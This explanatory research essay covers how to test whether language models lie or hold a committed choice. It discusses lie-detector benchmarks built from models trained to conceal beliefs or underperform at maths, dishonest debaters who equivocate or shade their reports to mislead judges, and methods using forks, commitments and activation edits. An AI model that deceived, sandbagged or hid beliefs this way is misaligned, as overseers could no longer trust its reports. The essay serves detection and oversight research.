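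When Amy didn't know, the preference for denial was 33 percentage points higher in Gemma 4 26B and 13 points higher in Qwen 3.6 27B. Amy's knowledge therefore influenced the answer, which Wu and colleagues' test couldn't have shown. But the effect was much smaller when the question was worded negatively rather than positively, falling from 59 points to 8 for Gemma and from 25 to 1 for Qwen. The prompt also supplied the role and the situation, so the result doesn't show that the models had an aim of their own.

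Sampling can produce a false answer even when the model gave another answer a higher probability. On Shkolnikov's factual questions, the sampling settings usually ruled out the false answer, but when they didn't, about one in five sampled answers was false. Testers can exclude such cases only if they can see the probabilities.

### Training a model to hold a secret

Cooney and colleagues start with models that have been given a particular belief. They count a false statement as a lie only if the model believes the opposite in the context where it makes the statement. This is stricter than the standard in some earlier work, which required only that the model hold the opposite belief in some context. Pacchiardi and colleagues' check uses the looser standard, because a right answer to an ordinary question doesn't show what the model believed when it lied.

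Training a model to say something false doesn't guarantee that it believes the truth. A model trained to say that the sky is green might come to believe it, or might learn the sentence as a reflex. Cooney and colleagues examined seven existing families of models trained for testing lie detectors and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. A detector may fail on these models because they aren't lying, and an apparent success is equally hard to interpret.

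The researchers built their own test models by writing instructions that described a hidden belief, collecting the model's replies under those instructions, and having GPT-5.5 make small corrections to the replies. They then trained the model on them without the instructions, so the belief had to come from the weights, as a disposition.

Researchers checked for a model's belief in other conversations, using questions whose answers depended on the belief but didn't ask about it. In one example, the model believes the user is female, and the user asks it to translate "I went to the bakery" into French. The verb form depends on the speaker's gender, and the model writes the feminine "je suis allée". When the user asks directly, the model says it has no information about the user's gender.

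| Model | Share of new test questions where it acted on the belief |
|---|---|
| Male version from Liars' Bench | 49% |
| Gender models based on Qwen 3.5 27B | 60% |
| Gender models based on Qwen 3.6 27B | 78% |
| Models that underperform at maths | 94% |

These figures can fall below 100% even for a model that firmly holds the belief, because the belief is relevant to the questions but often isn't needed to answer them. The belief was evidently less settled in an earlier model trained to treat the user as female, which still assumed a male user 23% of the time.

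This is much better evidence of a stable state than a later answer in the same conversation, because the model produces the translation and the denial without either one in context for the other. It still doesn't establish what the model's state was when it made the denial. For that, Cooney and colleagues rely on the written reasoning, in which the model writes that it knows the user's gender and should deny it. They acknowledge that this reasoning may not reflect what the network computes, because they trained the model on similar reasoning.

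They also point out that showing a model holds a contrary belief is itself a form of lie detection, so researchers can build tests only from lies they can already detect in some setting. Every benchmark therefore lacks the lies that would matter most, those from a capable model that hides its aims everywhere.

Cooney and colleagues think it plausible that a detector could be useful as one of several tools in an audit, even if it picks up general misbehaviour rather than lying specifically. The distinction matters more for a safety argument, which might need to show, with at least 95% probability, that a model doesn't believe it has some harmful goal.

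The best detector of its kind reached a balanced accuracy of 0.91 on prompted lies by GLM 5.1, one of the stronger models tested. If it made both kinds of error equally often, a result of "honest" would multiply the odds of honesty by 0.91/0.09, or about 10. Someone who had thought honesty 50% likely would then think it 91% likely, still short of 95%. The did-you-lie probe scored 0.65 on trained lies, which under the same assumption would bring that person to only 65%.

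## How can a test rule out fitting after the fact?

A test can rule out fitting by hiding from the model whatever its answer would have to fit. The tester can put each question to a separate copy of the model, or record the model's choice before the questions begin. A model that habitually makes the same choice can still pass, so the tester also has to restart the game several times, and change the recorded choice to see whether the answers change with it.

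### Two suspects in separate rooms

Theoretical computer scientists worked on a similar problem in the 1980s. In an interactive proof, a powerful but untrustworthy prover tries to convince a verifier with limited computing power that a statement is true. The prover answers the verifier's questions, some of which are random. A single prover sees the whole exchange, so it can fit each answer to everything before it, like the rereader in the eight-object game.

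*Multi-Prover Interactive Proofs* (Ben-Or, Goldwasser and colleagues, 1988) gives the verifier two provers. The provers may agree on any strategy beforehand, but once the questions start they can't exchange messages or see each other's questions. Ben-Or and colleagues compare this to checking the alibi of two suspects in separate rooms, who may have rehearsed for a long time but can't anticipate random questions.

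Fortnow, Rompel and Sipser proved in *On the Power of Multi-Prover Interactive Protocols* that a verifier can check exactly the same statements with several separated provers as with an oracle. An oracle here is a fixed table that holds an answer to every possible question before the verifier asks anything.

Part of the proof shows how to make provers behave like a table. The verifier puts a large pool of provers in random order, sends each question to a fresh batch of n provers, and rejects the whole proof unless the batch is unanimous. The table's entry for each question is the majority answer across the pool. The verifier can accept a different answer only if every prover in the batch disagrees with the majority. The pool is large enough that dissenting provers never make up more than two thirds of those still unused, so the chance of this is at most (2/3)ⁿ per question, or about 0.0003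 for a batch of 20.

The provers therefore answer as if they were reading from a table filled in beforehand. But the table can contain lies, and it can be the same in every game. For language models, the shared weights and prompt correspond to the strategy that the suspects rehearsed.

In an earlier version of their paper, Fortnow and colleagues wrongly assumed that separated provers would treat several runs of a protocol independently even if the verifier ran them all at once. A prover that receives several questions together can let its answer to one depend on the others. A tester can easily make the same mistake with a model by forking a conversation and then sending a copy ten questions in one message. Sending each copy only one question avoids this.

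A verifier can check more when it questions several provers that cannot communicate with each other. With one prover, it can check the answer to any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. Separating the provers extends this to any problem in NEXP, where a written proof may be exponentially long. Most theorists believe that NEXP contains problems outside PSPACE.

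### A sealed envelope

The other way to stop an answerer from adapting is to have it commit to an answer early. Crépeau's *Commitment* illustrates this with an envelope. Bob writes "I owe you $100" on a piece of paper, seals it in an envelope and hands it to a receiver. This commitment is hiding, because the receiver can't read the note without opening the envelope, and binding, because Bob can no longer change the note.

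If the player in a guessing game seals the secret number in an envelope before the first question, they can't have chosen that number to fit their answers.

Rotem (2023), in *Topics in Cryptography (CS 355) Lecture #3*, describes a digital envelope that uses a hash function H, the kind of code that Gemini offered to publish for its Hangman word:

c = H(m, r)

Here m is the message and r is a long random string. The sender publishes the code c at the start and reveals m and r at the end, and anyone can then recompute c. If the secret is a number from 1 to 10, the random string is needed because the receiver could otherwise hash all ten numbers and see which one gives c.

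Rotem also bounds the chance of cheating, under the idealised assumption that H behaves like a random function. If codes are λ bits long, a sender who tries q inputs has a probability of at most (q² + 1)/2^λ of finding two messages that fit the same code. With 256-bit codes and 2⁸⁰ attempts, this bound is about 2⁻⁹⁶.

Ben-Or and colleagues built an envelope that doesn't need a hash function, because it relies on separation. One prover commits to a bit m (0 or 1) and the other reveals it. Beforehand, the provers secretly agree on a random digit r, which is 0, 1 or 2. The verifier sends the first prover a random bit c and gets back

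E = r + m (mod 3) if c = 0, or E = −r + m (mod 3) if c = 1,

where "mod 3" means the remainder after dividing by 3. This number tells the verifier nothing about m, because r is random. Later, the second prover reveals r, and the verifier works out m.

Suppose r and m are both 1. Then E is 2 if c is 0, and 0 if c is 1. To pretend that m was 0, the second prover would have to claim that r was 2 in the first case and 0 in the second. It never saw c, which was the first prover's question, so it picks the right false value only half the time. If the provers repeat the procedure 20 times for the same bit, a false reveal succeeds about once in a million attempts.

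Sealing a number in a file before the questions begin proves that the number existed by then, but not that the model used it to answer. If the software seals a 7 and the model never reads the file, the model will answer from habit or from the transcript, and its answers will still match the file if it habitually says 7. If the software instead draws the number at random from ten options, a habitual 7 will match only one time in ten. But the model is then no longer choosing the number, so the test shows only whether it can keep to a choice, not whether it can make one.

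### Asking an earlier copy what it meant

AI safety researchers have combined separation with commitment in AI debate, where two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a human judges. Ideally, the judge looks only at the small point on which the debaters finally disagree. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes debate as one of the main proposals for supervising systems whose work people can't check directly.

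A dishonest debater can use a word in two senses. Suppose it claims that there are five primes up to 10, because there are three between 0 and 5 (2, 3 and 5) and two between 5 and 10 (5 and 7). There are only four. Each count is defensible if "between" includes the endpoints, but then the debater has counted 5 twice. If the opponent objects, the debater can say that the second range starts after 5, and hope that the judge has forgotten the first reading.

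*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) credits Barnes and Christiano with a remedy called cross-examination. At any point, a debater may erase the opponent's memory of the debate, ask whether some proposition is true or false, and bring the answer back into the main debate. In the example, the honest debater asks an earlier copy of the opponent whether "between 5 and 10" includes 5. If it does, the two ranges overlap and their prime counts can't simply be added. If it doesn't, the second range contains only one prime. The copy answers without information about which objection will follow, so it can't choose the safer reading. If several copies give different readings, the honest debater can show the judge the discrepancy.

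Cross-examining a language model is easy because, as *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) points out, the tester can query the same model with the earlier debate messages removed from its context. The paper also proves how much cross-examination helps for problems with a definite step-by-step solution. One debater writes out the whole computation, the other points to a step it considers wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The judge's work grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so going from a thousand steps to a million only about doubles it.

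In 2019, Barnes and Christiano's team at OpenAI tried debate with human players on physics puzzles, such as what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with an air bubble inside it melts. The team wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. Free-form debates didn't work reliably, even when capable judges spent about an hour on them, because dishonest debaters dodged questions and changed what their terms meant.

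Nobody can copy a human debater, so the team approximated cross-examination by backtracking. If a player explained an earlier claim in a way that surprised the opponent, the two went back to the round where the player made it, settled what it meant and replayed the debate from there. The team found cross-examination promising in several examples, which is weaker evidence than a measured success rate.

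Their later trials ran into a problem that cross-examination doesn't solve. A dishonest debater can give a long argument with an error that neither side can locate. For instance, it might claim that a huge number has no prime factor below some well-chosen X and none above it. The honest debater can prove that the number has prime factors without being able to find them, so it knows that one of the claims is false but not which. Every copy of the dishonest debater would repeat both claims, so the argument is consistent and settled in advance even though it is wrong.

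Later work avoids this for some problems. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) handles claims that remain true when a few pieces of the supporting evidence turn out to be false, and Li and colleagues strengthen its guarantees. In their example, a claim counts as true if most published papers support it, and a debater says that two thirds do. If the claim is false, she must have misreported at least a sixth of all the papers. Checking one paper at random from those she counts as support would then find a misreported one with probability at least (1/6)/(2/3), or one in four. If she instead says that 50 out of 99 papers support the claim, one misreported paper could overturn it, and her opponent might have to check all 50 to find it. Under the new rules, the opponent can object that her argument is too sensitive, and she loses.

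A debater can also pass every check and still have some freedom in what it reports. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, analysed a debate with cross-examination in which one side reports probabilities and the judge tolerates small errors. That side can shade each report slightly in the same direction and still win, and the information leaked this way can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. As a remedy, they propose comparing reports over a sliding window of rounds, which reveals a steady bias. Any consistency test with a tolerance has this weakness, so a tester should check the direction of small discrepancies as well as their size.

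### From debate to a guessing game

The same ideas give a procedure for testing whether a model has held a choice. The example is the numbers game, with a secret number from 1 to 10.

1. **Record the choice.** The model writes its number in private notes before any question, and the software shows only a fixed reply such as "DONE". For a system that normally keeps no notes, the tester also plays games without them and compares the two.
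2. **Fork before asking.** The tester copies the conversation, private notes included, while several numbers still fit the answers. Each copy gets one question, at a temperature above 0, since at temperature 0 all copies asked the same question would agree anyway.
3. **Vary the wording and the order of the options.** Some copies name the number, some answer yes/no questions about it, and some pick it from a shuffled list.
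4. **Start again.** The tester plays several fresh games with the same visible opening.
5. **Change the record.** The tester edits the private notes, or alters the internal state that seems to hold the choice, and checks whether the answers follow.

If a model answers questions by looking up a 7 in notes written before the questions were asked, the agreement among its answers isn't retroactive coherence. The model is still reading text, but the note had already fixed all the answers.

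Varying the wording reveals answers that depend on how a question is asked. A model that says no to every guess, as some did in tests by Huang and colleagues, may still name 7 when someone asks for its number. Pairs of opposite questions, such as "Is it odd?" and "Is it even?", identify a model that always says yes. But a model with a strong habit can answer consistently however the questions are worded, so the third step can't separate habit from choice.

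### Twenty reveals

Suppose a model holds no choice, and names 7 with probability 0.6 whenever someone asks for its number. The tester forks one game and asks 20 copies. The chance that all 20 say 7 is

0.6²⁰ ≈ 0.00004,

or about one in 27,000. On average, 12 copies will say 7 and the other eight will name other numbers. A model that holds a 7 says 7 in every copy, so 20 matching reveals multiply the odds of a held choice by about 27,000, compared with this particular model.

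A model with a fixed habit of saying 7 would also always give 20 matching reveals, so the matches don't change the odds of a held choice relative to that habit. Suppose an observer thinks that a model without a held choice has a one in ten chance of being a habitual 7-sayer. Then 20 matching reveals multiply the overall odds of a held choice by just under 10, and further reveals can't raise this factor above 10.

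Even an imperfect habit can produce identical answers. When asked for a random number, GPT-4o named 7 in 97% of calls. A model with that rate will name 7 in all of 20 consecutive calls 54% of the time.

The tester can distinguish a choice from a habit by playing fresh games, because a choice made for one game must stay fixed within that game but vary across games. Suppose the tester plays ten games and takes 20 forked reveals from each. To make the comparison as hard as possible, suppose also that the model with a held choice favours 7, picking it in 60% of games and spreading the rest evenly over the other nine numbers. The model without a held choice reveals 7 in 60% of forks and spreads the rest in the same way.

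| | Expected 7s in 200 reveals | Two reveals from the same game match | Two reveals from different games match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run-specific choice | 120 | 100% | 38% |
| Disposition (always 7) | 200 | 100% | 100% |
| No choice held | 120 | 38% | 38% |

The top and bottom rows have the same total, so a tester can tell them apart only by grouping the 200 reveals by game. The clearest sign of a held choice is a game in which all 20 copies answer 3, followed by one in which all 20 answer 7. A model with a held choice would pick 7 in all ten games only 0.6% of the time, so ten games are usually enough.

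The visible opening has to be identical in every game. Otherwise, a difference in wording could produce the pattern in the top row even if the model had not chosen a number. If the opening is fixed and the model has no private notes, the pattern in the top row cannot occur, and the test can only measure how strongly the model favours one number. The bottom row applies only if the tester forks the game before the answers have ruled out any numbers.

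The full procedure takes 200 calls for ten games with 20 reveals each, and testing four wordings with three option orders would raise this to 2,400. A tester with little money should probably start with one reveal from each of ten fresh games. If all ten name 7, the model almost certainly has a strong habit of choosing it, and more forks of the same game would add little information.

### Changing the record

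Forks and fresh games show a pattern that a held choice would explain. To find out whether the answers depend on the record, the tester has to change the record. If the number in the notes is 7, for example, the tester can change it to 3, leave everything else the same, and ask fresh copies of the model new questions.

| Question | Note says 7 | Note says 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Is it greater than 5? | yes | no |
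| Is it odd? | yes | yes |
| Is it a multiple of 3? | no | yes |

A model that uses its notes should change its first and third answers and keep the second. A model that picks 7 out of habit will keep answering as if the number were 7, and one that only fits its answers to the visible conversation won't follow the edited note either. The second question is a control, because an edit that merely confused the model might change that answer too.

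This version needs no access to the network's internals, but it works only on notes that the tester can edit. If a company returns a model's reasoning in encrypted form, the tester can keep it or leave it out but can't replace a 7 with a 3. Leaving it out still provides a little evidence. If the 20 copies give the same answer when the reasoning is included and different answers when it is left out, the reasoning probably contained the choice.

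With an open-weight model, the tester can also alter the activations. If the model's notes record its choice as 7, the tester can leave that text unchanged but replace the activations at the tokens before the question with those from a game where the note says 3. If the answers change to fit 3, the copied activations carry the choice. Without notes, there is no run-specific choice to copy, but the tester can look for an activation pattern that favours 7 when the model writes "DONE", and weaken it.

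Such changes can produce both false positives and false negatives. Pushing a model towards "3" may just make it more likely to write that word, so it is better to ask questions whose answers don't contain the number. Varying the timing of the change also helps. In Lindsey's experiment, an injected concept worked only if it came before the forced word. A failed intervention is hard to interpret because the change may have been too small or in the wrong place.

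Reading activations without changing them is easier but proves less, because a probe can pick up something that only correlates with the choice. Zhang and colleagues trained simple probes to read a model's preference between two answers. The probes' readings correlated with the actual preference at 0.93 to 0.96 when training and testing used the same kind of prompt. They did worse on a kind of prompt they hadn't been trained on, especially when the instructions were worded differently. A probe that does worse when the wording changes may have learned the prompt's format along with the preference.

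*Before the Choice* (2026), a study of whether models represent their options before choosing one, has a related difficulty. Its probe decoded the continuation that the model went on to choose with 75.6% accuracy, but the one it rejected with only 52.1%. The paper does not conclude from this gap that the model had already made the chosen branch more prominent, partly because the two sets of cases weren't closely comparable and partly because the probe may have picked up a choice that the model reconstructed backwards. In that case, the fitting after the fact would have happened inside the network.
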